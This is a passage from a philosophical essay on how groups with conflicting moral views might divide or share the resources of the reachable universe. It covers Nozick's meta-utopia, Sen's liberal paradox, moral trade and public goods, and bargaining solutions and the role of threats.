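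Forethought is much less hopeful about deals between people with linear views. If two groups of hedonists see almost no value in each other's favourite pleasures and divide the universe equally, each gets half the value it could have had. A coin toss for the whole universe would give each group the same expected value, so dividing it adds only certainty, which has no value on a linear view. With ten such groups of equal size, each would get a tenth.

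Some of the competition would also come from selfish people, since a selfish wish, such as for ever more shrines to oneself, can be linear too. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is altruistic when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. Supporters of any single linear view might therefore start with a small share of resources and find few people willing to sell them more.

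### A framework for many utopias

Nozick proposed a much finer division in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* because he thought people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls his alternative a "meta-utopia", in which many utopias can exist side by side. Anyone may found a community on any principles and try to attract members. A central authority stops communities from attacking one another and protects each person's right to leave. A community's rules can be as strict as its members will accept.

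Nozick also argues that nobody knows enough to design the best society. He asks readers to imagine cavemen trying to work out the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether we are in a better position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes the framework as a discovery procedure in which people try different communities, and the communities that suit their members survive and attract imitators.

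Whether someone can accept this framework depends on what they want for other people. Nozick distinguishes "existential" utopians, who want a particular community for themselves and anyone else it appeals to, from "missionary" utopians, who hope to persuade everyone to join but will not force them. Both can live within the framework, but "imperialistic" utopians cannot, because they would force everyone into a single pattern. Nozick replies that you can't satisfy everyone, especially if some people will be satisfied only when others are not.

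Demanding ideals may also attract few volunteers. Nozick estimated that about 6% of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live on a kibbutz, and suspected that the prospect of so few recruits tempts socialists to impose socialism on others. If communities received galaxies in proportion to their membership, people with unusual ideals would get only a small share.

In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) pictures a free society as a group of islands with competing and overlapping authorities. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book, Norton (2003) explains that the islands may be illiberal to any degree, provided people can leave. Kukathas puts toleration before personal autonomy and doubts that everyone needs to examine their way of life. His example is a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who has never questioned his beliefs but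 has a family, friends, pride in his skills and a religion that gives his life meaning. Norton agrees that a liberal society should tolerate illiberal groups, but thinks the right to leave means little without an education and some way to make a living elsewhere. Otherwise the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas quotes.

According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia*, Nozick thought his framework was equivalent to a minimal state, but Kukathas disagrees. A thought experiment in blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) shows how quickly the authority's duties can grow. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A united government forbids war between the islands. It then has to deal with pollution that crosses borders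 and broadcasts that some communities don't want to receive. It also teaches every child about the other islands, flies out anyone who asks to leave, and taxes people who move away after enjoying expensive public services.

Alexander doubts that this would work on Earth, which has no empty frontier. Americans can already choose among fifty states with different laws, yet few move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and family where they are. Space would provide the frontier but make leaving even harder, because someone born into an unbearable community could not expect to reach the next galaxy within a human lifetime.

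In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) describes a further difficulty with borders. If people and ideas move freely, one aggressive culture might spread to every community and end the diversity the framework was supposed to protect. If every community seals itself off, diversity survives, but so do the worst societies, and nobody can escape them. Whatever anyone decides, the expansion of space will eventually cut distant civilisations off from each other, so that they could neither conquer nor help one another.

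### When people care what happens elsewhere

All of these proposals assume that each group can be content with control over its own territory. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that even a small amount of personal control can conflict with giving people what they want. Most people think that society should leave some choices to you, such as whether your walls are pink or white, or whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Most also think that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should not choose the one they like less. Sen showed that no rule can always respect both principles if people may have any preferences at all.

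Amartya Sen's best-known example, which an article at Econlib describes, involves a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same pattern can arise between galaxies. Suppose preservationists own one galaxy, settlers own another, and the only fleet can settle either galaxy or stay at home.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservationists | Fleet stays at home | Settle the preservationists' galaxy | Settle the settlers' galaxy |
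| Settlers | Settle the preservationists' galaxy | Settle the settlers' galaxy | Fleet stays at home |

The preservationists would rather settle their own galaxy with great care than see the settlers' galaxy stripped bare. The settlers would like a new home, but they would be even happier if the preservationists started settling too.

The preservationists should decide between settling their own galaxy and keeping the fleet at home, and they would keep it at home. The settlers should decide between settling their own galaxy and keeping the fleet at home, and they would send it. But both groups would rather settle the preservationists' galaxy than the settlers'. So staying at home beats settling the preservationists' galaxy, which beats settling the settlers' galaxy, which beats staying at home. Whichever option they choose, one of the principles favours a different one.

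If each group controls its own galaxy, the fleet goes to the settlers' galaxy, although both groups prefer another outcome. They could get that outcome through a contract in which the preservationists settle their own galaxy and the settlers leave their own untouched. Both groups would gain, but each would give up control of its own territory, and the universe was divided to give them that control.

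The contradiction disappears if the settlers care most about their own galaxy, because then the two groups no longer agree on an alternative. But the preservationists still have to watch a galaxy being dismantled. Territorial rights can establish who gets to decide without making the decision easier to accept.

*The impossibility of a Paretian republican* notes that a standard way out of Sen's paradox is to restrict the preferences that people may have. One could, for example, disregard preferences about other people's private affairs. It seems right to disregard a wish to control how a neighbour sleeps, but wrong to disregard an objection to torture in a neighbouring galaxy, because the victims are not part of their owner's private affairs. A division that treats both preferences as meddling would give people with suffering-focused views no reason to accept it.

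### What division offers the four views

The human-centred person is the easiest to satisfy. One galaxy is enough, and a separate government would address the fear that digital minds might outvote humans. This works only if the larger neighbouring civilisation keeps respecting the border.

The total utilitarian can do almost as well, as long as the other groups want little and no rival linear view claims a large share. What the utilitarian has to give up depends mostly on the preservationist.

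Humanity would leave more than 95% of observable galaxies alone even if it settled every galaxy it could reach. So a preservationist who only wants most galaxies to stay wild doesn't need any reachable ones set aside, unless aliens settle the rest. This would do little to satisfy a preservationist who objects to the destruction humanity causes, because humanity could never have touched those galaxies.

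For that person, the share needed depends on how quickly the value of additional wilderness declines. The table uses the same kind of curve as before, scaled so that leaving the whole reachable universe untouched counts as 100%. The first two preservationists differ in how much wilderness they need to get halfway to their ceiling, and the third values every galaxy equally.

| Share of reachable galaxies left untouched | Halfway point at 1% | Halfway point at 10% | Every galaxy counts equally |
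|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 92% | 50% |

The first column may describe a preservationist who mainly wants a large sample of every kind of galaxy. A reserve of 10%, or two billion galaxies, would give them most of what they want and leave about 90% for the total utilitarian. In the second column, a similar result requires half of the universe. In the third, every galaxy one side gains is lost to the other, and dividing the universe is no better than a coin toss.

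A total utilitarian might give up very little by promising to leave the most distant reachable galaxies alone. About half of the reachable galaxies lie in the outermost fifth of the radius. Settlers would get there last, and they will never get there if their ships cannot exceed 80% of the speed of light. Since promising not to take galaxies you can't reach concedes little, a preservationist might reasonably ask for some nearby ones too.

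Division does least for people with suffering-focused views. If they received a quarter of the galaxies and kept them empty, three quarters of the terrible lives would remain. A rule that cut the rate of terrible lives everywhere from one in a billion to one in a trillion would leave only a thousandth of them, even if they received no galaxies. So they would do better to trade territory for limits on what others may do with their galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom think many views could support such limits, since humanity can thrive without creating lives of superhuman misery. They would include measures against the highly efficient production of suffering in any consensus policy, even if the measures left humans somewhat worse off.

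## Using the same resources to serve several values

A moral trade is an exchange between parties with different moral views that each thinks makes the world better. For example, someone might give up galaxies in return for limits on what others do with theirs. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) explains the idea with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but eats meat because he thinks animals don't matter morally. Each thinks the other is missing an easy way to do good. So Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to poverty relief, and either can end the deal at any time.

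By accepting a small inconvenience, Paul gets Victoria to give several hundred dollars a year to the poor. She would never have given that much for poverty alone, but the deal roughly doubles how much she reduces animal suffering, and neither has changed the other's mind.

People who want opposite things can trade too, if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they have some disagreement about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the two donations together at $500 for their own side, and should still prefer the swap if a dollar for Oxfam does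 more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

Moral trades usually need more trust than ordinary ones. A greengrocer's customer gets the apples on the spot, but Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. Receipts, occasional checks and deposits that a cheat would lose can help. Knowing what the other person would have done without the deal is harder, since Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway. Someone might even start eating meat so that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord thinks such incentives could cancel much of the benefit in some areas, but he doubts they would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that had this effect.

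### Why a deal can beat a fight

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the whole future. The deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if they are equally likely to win, each side's expected value is 50.

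They could instead make a deal in which the welfarists remove about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The welfarists would keep some members of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik suggests that each side might value this result at about 60.

The extra value comes from choosing which animals to remove. If the welfarists removed 60% at random, the ecologists might lose about 60 points, and the two scores would still add up to 100. If they start with the animals that matter least to the ecologists, they can gain 60 points while the ecologists lose only 40.

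A graph makes the general condition clearer. Put the welfarists' score, W, on the horizontal axis and the ecologists' score, E, on the vertical axis. Fights with different odds lie on a straight line from 100 on one axis to 100 on the other. For the possible deals, Tomasik uses the curve

E = 100 − W²/100.

Giving the welfarists their first 20 points lowers the ecologists' score by only 4, while giving them their last 20 lowers it by 36. The curve therefore bulges outward from the line, and for any odds of winning there are deals that both sides prefer to a fight. At even odds, they could each get about 62. The two sides would have to bargain over which deal to choose.

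The curve flattens into the line if both sides have linear views and neither values anything that pleases the other. This was true of the two groups of hedonists, for whom dividing the universe was no better than tossing a coin for it. Such opponents may still gain by trading if they need different materials. In one of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maker needs planets with iron and carbon, while someone who wants to run happy minds needs stars for energy, so they can swap planets for stars.

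With increasing returns, the curve bends inward. Suppose someone believes that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, and wants to build the largest one possible. Half the available matter would give them only a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half the maximum, so they would rather gamble than share. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

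People who prefer to gamble still don't have to fight, because a lottery can be a form of trade. Ord imagines two people who would achieve much more by working together on one project, although each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. If they toss a coin to choose the project, both can expect to do better than they would alone. Two people who each want to build a giant brain could also toss a coin, which would save the resources that a war would destroy.

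### Hybrid goods

Tomasik's robot animals are an attempt at a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores highly on two or more moral views. Forethought gives the example of a society shared by people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. If its inhabitants can be both very blissful and very wise, neither group gives up much, and each benefits from all the resources instead of half.

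Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor explain this method's limit for linear views in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). Suppose two groups own half the universe each. If each uses its half separately, it gets 50% of the value it would get from owning everything. A perfect hybrid good would give both 100%, so the most either group can do is double its value. If the best hybrid is 70% as good as each group's own favourite, both get 1.4 times the value they would get separately. If it is less than half as good, both do better separately.

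When groups have unequal shares of the resources, the smaller group can gain much more. A group with 10% could in theory gain tenfold, while its partner with 90% could gain only about 11%. A hundred equal groups could each gain a hundredfold only with a hybrid that was nearly perfect by all their standards, and Forethought doubts that such a hybrid would usually exist.

Small disagreements can make hybrids harder to find than large ones do. Two people who both think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, may find no activity that serves both. Either might find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist. Hedonists with different favourite pleasures have the same problem.

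The four views described earlier seem to leave more room for sharing resources. Minds that feel only degrees of bliss, as Pearce proposes, would suit both a total utilitarian and someone with a suffering-focused view, if such minds can work. Settlers who built their homes from asteroids and left the planets alone might satisfy a preservationist who cares mostly about planets, though they could then house fewer people. These hybrids don't have to be perfect, because several of the views are not linear.

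### Goods that everyone values a little

Much larger gains are possible if people who want different things for themselves also share a weaker interest in something else. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each owner values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and places no value on other people's copies.

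If the owners act separately, they all choose copies. If they all switch to flourishing civilisations, each owner gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of civilisations, which they value as highly as 1,000 galaxies of copies. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, without anyone becoming less selfish.

The shared good in this example is a moral public good, something many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who described the same pattern in 1962. Poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally whether he or someone else relieved it. He concluded that many people might be willing to give, but only if everyone else did.

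If N people each value the private good r times as much as the shared one, switching to the shared good multiplies the value each person gets by N/r. So a thousand owners would gain nothing in this example, and ten would lose heavily. Forethought's more detailed version adds ordinary needs such as food and shelter, which matter a lot at first but less as people get richer. It assumes that the world has $100 trillion and that people value a dollar spent on copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

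| Who decides | Ordinary needs | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people act together, for each dollar one of them gives, the group gives $10 billion in total. This makes the shared good twice as attractive as copies, so they stop buying copies.

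If this model is roughly right, a good future doesn't require most people to be very altruistic. What they agree on matters more. Forethought warns that they might agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, or on something worthless, such as a nature reserve covering large parts of space. A preservationist, though, would consider that reserve close to ideal.

### Getting people to pay

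Each of the million owners would like to keep making copies while all the others switch. An owner who switches gives up a galaxy of copies for a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, which they value only a thousandth as much. This is the free-rider problem, which governments usually solve with taxes.

Taxes also fall on people who don't value what the government buys, and a majority may refuse to fund what a minority cares about. Forethought still considers taxation the best method available, and recommends spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. This is a problem for Nozick's framework of independent communities, because an authority that only keeps the peace and protects the right to leave could not collect such a tax. The communities might end up with a universe that nearly all of them liked less than one they could have created with the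 same resources.

Voluntary contracts work surprisingly badly, although they look more attractive. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or confused person can block the deal, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them.

Forethought calculated how often such a contract would succeed if people followed their own interests. In a group of 1,000 who value the shared good 1% as much as the private one, each person would have about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract would reach the 90% threshold about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good only 0.001% as much, a successful contract would give each of them $900 worth of benefit for $1, but it would succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts. Offering signers a small payment if the contract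 fails helps little, because people are tempted to hold back by the chance that it will succeed without them.

Advanced technology could create new ways to cheat. Someone who expects a contract might alter their mind so that they no longer care about the shared good. Nobody would then ask them to contribute, and their former self would still get what it wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to sign the contract. The organisers could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might alter their minds before the organisers made that promise. Forethought has not ruled out a solution, perhaps one in which people contribute over many rounds and can see who contributed in earlier ones.

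A stranger proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. It assumes that the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains huge numbers of agents who reason much as we do but are too far away for us to affect. Under evidential decision theory, you treat your choice as evidence about theirs. If you spend a dollar on something you all value instead of on copies of yourself, they probably do the equivalent, and you benefit from their spending as well as your own. You would get nothing from their spending on copies of themselves.

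ECL would remove the temptation to free-ride, because you could not expect others to contribute if you didn't. It would also give a sole ruler of Earth a reason to fund shared goods. But it works only for people who accept this way of making decisions and think that enough distant agents resemble them, so a compromise that relied on it would not motivate anyone who thinks that choices matter only through what they cause. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree among themselves about how large ECL's effect would be.

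### When the result fails

The thousandfold gain depends on people valuing both goods linearly. Many people don't behave that way now. Donors who learn that some charities are far more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. They seem to set aside a fixed share for good causes. Coordination makes each contribution to shared goods go further, but people like this would not contribute more.

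If private wishes have diminishing returns, spreading power widely can even reduce the resources that go to shared goods. Suppose that each person wants one private galaxy and has no use for a second. A single ruler of two million galaxies would keep one and devote the rest to the shared good. If a million people held those galaxies instead, and each valued a private galaxy more than a million times as much as a shared one, they would keep one each and leave only half for the shared good. With other kinds of diminishing returns, a large group devotes more to the shared good than a single ruler does if its members act together, and less if they don't.

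People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group rather than with everyone. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values their country's good a hundredth as much as private goods, and the good of everyone a ten-thousandth as much. If a billion of the world's 10 billion people share this nationalism, cooperating with them is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as cooperating with everybody. So a civilisation could become very good at funding each faction's goals but never fund the goals they all share.

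### Preventing suffering as a shared aim

Preventing extreme suffering seems an unusually strong candidate for a moral public good. People can agree that torture is terrible without agreeing on what makes a life go well. Two hedonists who see no value in each other's favourite pleasures can both object to agony. Prevention may also require little sacrifice, since people could keep their galaxies and give up only the uses that cause agony.

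Suppose that each of the million owners could end all the suffering in their galaxy by giving up 1% of its value to them. To each owner, ending the suffering in one galaxy, whoever owns it, is worth only a millionth as much as a private galaxy. An owner who acted alone would give up 10,000 times what the result was worth to them. But if all of them acted, each would give up 1% of a galaxy and gain the equivalent of a whole one. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even very weak concern can make acting together worthwhile when many people share it.

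It must be more than zero, though, and it must cover the beings who suffer. Owners who believe that digital minds feel nothing would see no benefit in protecting them, and current theories of consciousness could not settle the argument. Few people want suffering for its own sake, but many value something that involves it. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks that respecting nature includes respecting "painful killings for the purpose of life support". Substitutes might not satisfy everyone who feels this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods, even if he never saw them, and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".

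A single defector can also do far more damage here than with most public goods. If one owner in a million goes back to making copies, the others lose a millionth of the flourishing civilisations, but if that owner fills a galaxy with torture instead, about one life in a million is terrible, which is a thousand times the rate in the sixty-billion-year future. A contract that 90% of owners sign would therefore be a poor safeguard, which is a reason to prefer a rule that binds everybody, such as a ban on creating minds in agony, with taxes to pay for enforcing it.

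Most people would probably stop giving up resources before every terrible life had been prevented. Someone with a strict lexical view would still regard the result as worse than an empty universe, and might wonder whether to obstruct settlement instead of helping it go better. If a deal would reduce the expected number of terrible lives by 90%, obstruction would do better only if it had more than a 90% chance of stopping settlement entirely, which is hard to imagine for a small movement. If the deal offered a reduction of only 10%, obstruction would need only a better than 10% chance. So the case for cooperation depends on how much the other parties will concede.

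Tomasik, whose main aim is to reduce suffering, thinks promoting compromise is among the most important things people with that aim can do. They can offer stars and planets they have little use for in exchange for concessions. He compares suffering to pollution. If a factory can switch to a cleaner process at a small extra cost, its neighbours can pay it to do so. People concerned about suffering could likewise give others resources in return for using slightly less efficient programs that feel no pain. Forethought makes a similar point about a minority who care about digital minds. If better treatment takes few resources, they could secure a great deal of it by trading with a majority who hardly care either way.

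Even without payment, partial agreements can prevent much of the harm. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective but painful method. Campaigners want to ban the method, while the company wants no limits on it. They settle on a law that allows the method only when an ethics committee agrees that the company needs it, and most of the suffering stops.

He suggests that suffering reducers should cooperate first and stop for a while if others don't cooperate in return, a strategy that does well in repeated games. He also argues that compromise is a good investment for people who may later change their minds about ethics, since it serves many views at once. But Forethought notes that a group able to act together may be easier to threaten with something all its members hate. People with suffering-focused views would bear more of that risk and get less of the benefit.

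### Would people accept moral trades?

Some people have already made such trades. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Al Gore's supporters in states where the result was certain with Ralph Nader's supporters in states where it was close, so that they could vote for each other's candidates. Gore gained votes where they might decide the election, and Nader still got as many votes towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. Ord reports that thousands of people could post and match offers, and a federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal.

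In 2012, a website called RePledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donations and send the money to charity instead, much as in the example of Rebecca and Christopher. It closed before any trades took place. Ord presumed that unresolved legal questions were the reason, but the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc says in the working paper *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that the site lacked money.

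Pelc tested the same kind of swap in two survey experiments with more than 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone about to give $100 to the opposite side. They could agree to send both donations to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. For half of the participants, the two sides were Democrats and Republicans, and for the other half they were supporters and opponents of abortion rights. About 86% of the first group and 73% of the second accepted the swap.

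The second experiment took place in the last days of the campaign. It involved 2,139 Democrats and Republicans and offered a less appealing alternative, the conservation of public parks. Still, 83% agreed, including 78% of people with strong party loyalties and 88% of moderates. It made almost no difference whether the other person was a moderate or a committed opponent.

Participants in Pelc's first experiment were most often concerned that the other person would not keep their word. About 27% chose this as their main concern for the party-political swap and 23% for the abortion swap. Few thought they would be betraying their beliefs, but the share rose from 4% to 12% when the subject was abortion. It mattered little whether people tended to judge actions by their consequences or by moral rules. In the second experiment, atheists were more willing to trade, and believers were less willing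 to trade the more important religion was to them.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The participants handed over no money and gave up only a donation that an opponent would have cancelled out. They did not have to change how they lived, as Paul does, or agree to something they considered wrong. Pelc also found no significant evidence that agreeing to a swap made people friendlier towards the other party. However, the abstract of Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a later version of the paper, suggests that trading may increase political tolerance.

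In one attempt to make the idea seem normal, Pelc first had some participants read that members of Congress often trade votes to get their bills passed. This made them less willing to accept the deal. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by moral rules and absent among those who focus on consequences. Pelc thinks the comparison may have reminded people of their unease about bargaining over principles.

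The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have studied this unease by looking at sacred values, which people refuse to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. In experiments published in 2000, participants who faced such a trade-off affirmed the threatened value more strongly. Tomasik adds that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise.

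So a deal can fail even if it would leave both sides better off by their own standards. A preservationist who is offered a thousand rich star systems for one wild galaxy might see the offer as a bribe. But according to Tomasik, people are more willing to give up one sacred thing for another. The same preservationist might let the galaxy go if the settlers promised never to touch any world where life had begun on its own.

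## Setting the terms of the bargain and preventing threats

Even when a deal would be better for both sides than a fight, they may disagree about which deal to make. In Tomasik's example of a dispute over wild animals, two equally strong movements can each expect 50 points from a fight. Both would do better under a deal that gives the welfarists 70 and the ecologists 51, or under one that gives the welfarists 51 and the ecologists 74. Most methods for choosing between such deals start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails.

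### What happens if nobody agrees

Suppose a total utilitarian and a preservationist are negotiating over the reachable universe. If nobody may launch a ship without an agreement, every galaxy stays untouched when talks fail, so the preservationist has little reason to accept any offer. If anyone may launch without one, settlers will probably take most galaxies when talks fail, so the preservationist would gain from even a small reserve. Each person's preferences are the same in both cases, so a rule about who may act before an agreement could matter more than anything they say in the negotiations.

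Tomasik bases the disagreement point on the odds of winning a fight. If the welfarists have a 20% chance of victory, they can expect 20 points from fighting and should refuse any deal that offers less. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to a war, on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. Tomasik concedes that this amounts to "might makes right", but sees no way to avoid it.

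People often fight anyway, perhaps because each side overestimates or exaggerates its chances of winning. Conflict can also break out when each side knows exactly what the other wants. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a game in which one player claims some resources and another, who sees the claim only imperfectly, accepts or contests it. There is always some chance of conflict, which grows as the observation gets noisier. Neighbours who could watch each other's galaxies only from millions of light years away would presumably have this problem too.

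### Ways to divide the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of gains. If the two sides would get a and b without an agreement, they should maximise

(x − a)(y − b),

where x and y are their scores under the deal. When the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, Tomasik calculates that the Nash solution gives them about 88 points and the welfarists about 34. These are gains of 8 and 14 over fighting.

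Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. No other available deal is better for one side than the chosen deal without being worse for the other, and parties in identical positions get the same. The choice also stays the same if either side's scores are put in different units, or if deals the parties would not have chosen are removed. The condition about units is very useful here because the units of moral scores are arbitrary.

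The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. To avoid an odd result, it gives up Nash's condition about removing deals. Suppose two sides start from 0 and can have 75 each, or 100 for one and nothing for the other, or any lottery between these. Both methods choose 75 each. Then a new technology allows 100 for the first side and 70 for the second. The Nash solution switches to that deal, since 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so the second side loses 5 points even though the technology only added options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides about 77.

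A simpler idea is to divide resources in proportion to power, but this ignores what each side can do for the other. In one of Tomasik's examples, an agent that wants only paperclips has twice the power of one that wants only staples, so it gets two thirds of the resources. But if there is a way to fit paperclips inside staples, the staple maker can offer to include some paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources.

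*Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to take account of both. It imagines a galaxy-spanning republic meeting a slug that may own one leaf. Each side's outcomes are scored on a scale where 0 is what it gets without a deal and 1 is what it would get if it controlled all the other's decisions. The two then choose the outcome with the highest combined score. Because the republic has almost nothing to gain from controlling the slug, this rule gives great weight to the republic's smallest wishes and very little to the slug's.

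Readers of the post soon pointed out that if two people value resources linearly and one owns slightly more, that person ends up with everything. The poorer one would have done better without a deal. The post argues that such losses are acceptable because people who don't yet know whom they will meet can expect to gain more than they lose. But someone who bargains over the universe only once has no later deals in which to make up a loss.

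With three or more parties, some may break away and make their own deal, and Tomasik notes that economists have at least three rival ways of extending these bargaining solutions to larger groups. So the parties need some agreement about fairness before they can settle who gets what. I expect each party to prefer the rule that gives it the most.

### Parliaments and majorities

A group could also vote. Bostrom (2009) suggested an imaginary parliament as a guide for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor that leaves some details open. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) adds a voting rule called proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

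People who disagree with each other could use the same design, with seats allocated in proportion to the number of people who support each view. Donors already do something similar. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars by splitting their donations between causes in proportion to their confidence in each, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported this.

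The voting rule matters a lot to minorities. Suppose 60% of delegates mildly dislike some kind of experience that the other 40% consider the best thing in the universe. Under majority rule, the 60% can ban it everywhere without offering anything in return. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to the way most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best goods money can buy. Under proportional chances voting, the minority would have a 40% chance of getting its way, so the majority would have a reason to offer it some galaxies where the experience is legal.

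But the same rule also gives a group with terrible aims a chance of winning. If 1% of delegates want to fill the universe with torture, they have a 1% chance of winning unless the others make concessions to get them to drop that aim. A parliament that used this rule would need to exclude some options from the vote, and a majority could also abuse the power to exclude options.

### What a threat changes

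Suppose that two sides can reach any pair of scores on the curve

x² + y² = 100²,

and that both get 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each about 71. Now suppose the first side finds a credible way to bring the second down to −100 if there is no deal, at no cost to itself. The product to maximise becomes x(y + 100), and the solution moves to about 87 for the first side and 50 for the second. The second side has lost 21 points, although nobody has carried anything out.

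The table shows what happens as the threat gets worse. In each pair, the first side's score comes first.

| Second side's score if there is no deal | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71, 71 | 71, 71 |
| −100 | 87, 50 | 80, 60 |
| −300 | 96, 28 | 87, 49 |
| −1,000 | Almost 100, 10 | 94, 34 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts toward the first side more slowly as the threat grows, but with either solution the first side gains from being able to do harm. A threat is weaker if carrying it out would also hurt the side that makes it. If bringing the second side down to −100 would also bring the first side down to −50, the Nash solution gives the first side about 78 and the second about 62.

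Some central solutions in bargaining theory depend on threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a family of them, including Nash's, in which the payoffs come from imaginary contests between coalitions. Each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponents', so it benefits from hurting them even when doing so doesn't raise its own utility.

After a trade, both parties think the world is no worse than it would have been without the trade. Forethought explains that a threat may leave at least one party thinking the world is worse because someone made the threat, whether or not the victim gives in. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob loses the resources or sees the animals suffer, he would rather Alice had never been involved.

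*Gains from trade* distinguishes offers from threats by comparing them with what would have happened anyway. An offer improves on that default, and a threat makes it worse. The distinction is clear when two people bring their own goods to a market, but much less clear when a company says it will use painful training methods unless campaigners pay for gentler ones. If the company would have used the painful methods anyway, it is offering to stop. If it chose them to attract payment, it is committing extortion, but the campaigners may have no way to tell which is true.

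People who care most about victims are the most vulnerable to threats. Someone who loves wilderness can lose only the wilderness that exists, whereas someone who wants to prevent agony can face a threat to create any amount of it. If their view sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be, the threatener can always threaten something worse. Forethought also expects threats to cause specific harms to give more leverage than threats to destroy or withhold something good, given the same resources. And people with strong moral scruples may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

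### When threats are carried out

An executed threat is a harm carried out because the threatened party did not give in. The earlier formula for terrible lives applies here, with shares of resources instead of shares of lives. If 1% of resources go to executed threats and bads weigh the same as goods, the future loses 2% of its value. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the good uses contribute 0.99 and the executed threats subtract 1, so the future's total value is slightly negative.

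Moorhouse and MacAskill use this problem to sort moral views by whether bargaining and trade would produce a mostly great future. The middle column of the table covers the case where executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Type of view | If some threats are carried out | If none are |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
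| Bounded, joint aggregation, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, separate aggregation | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | Likely |
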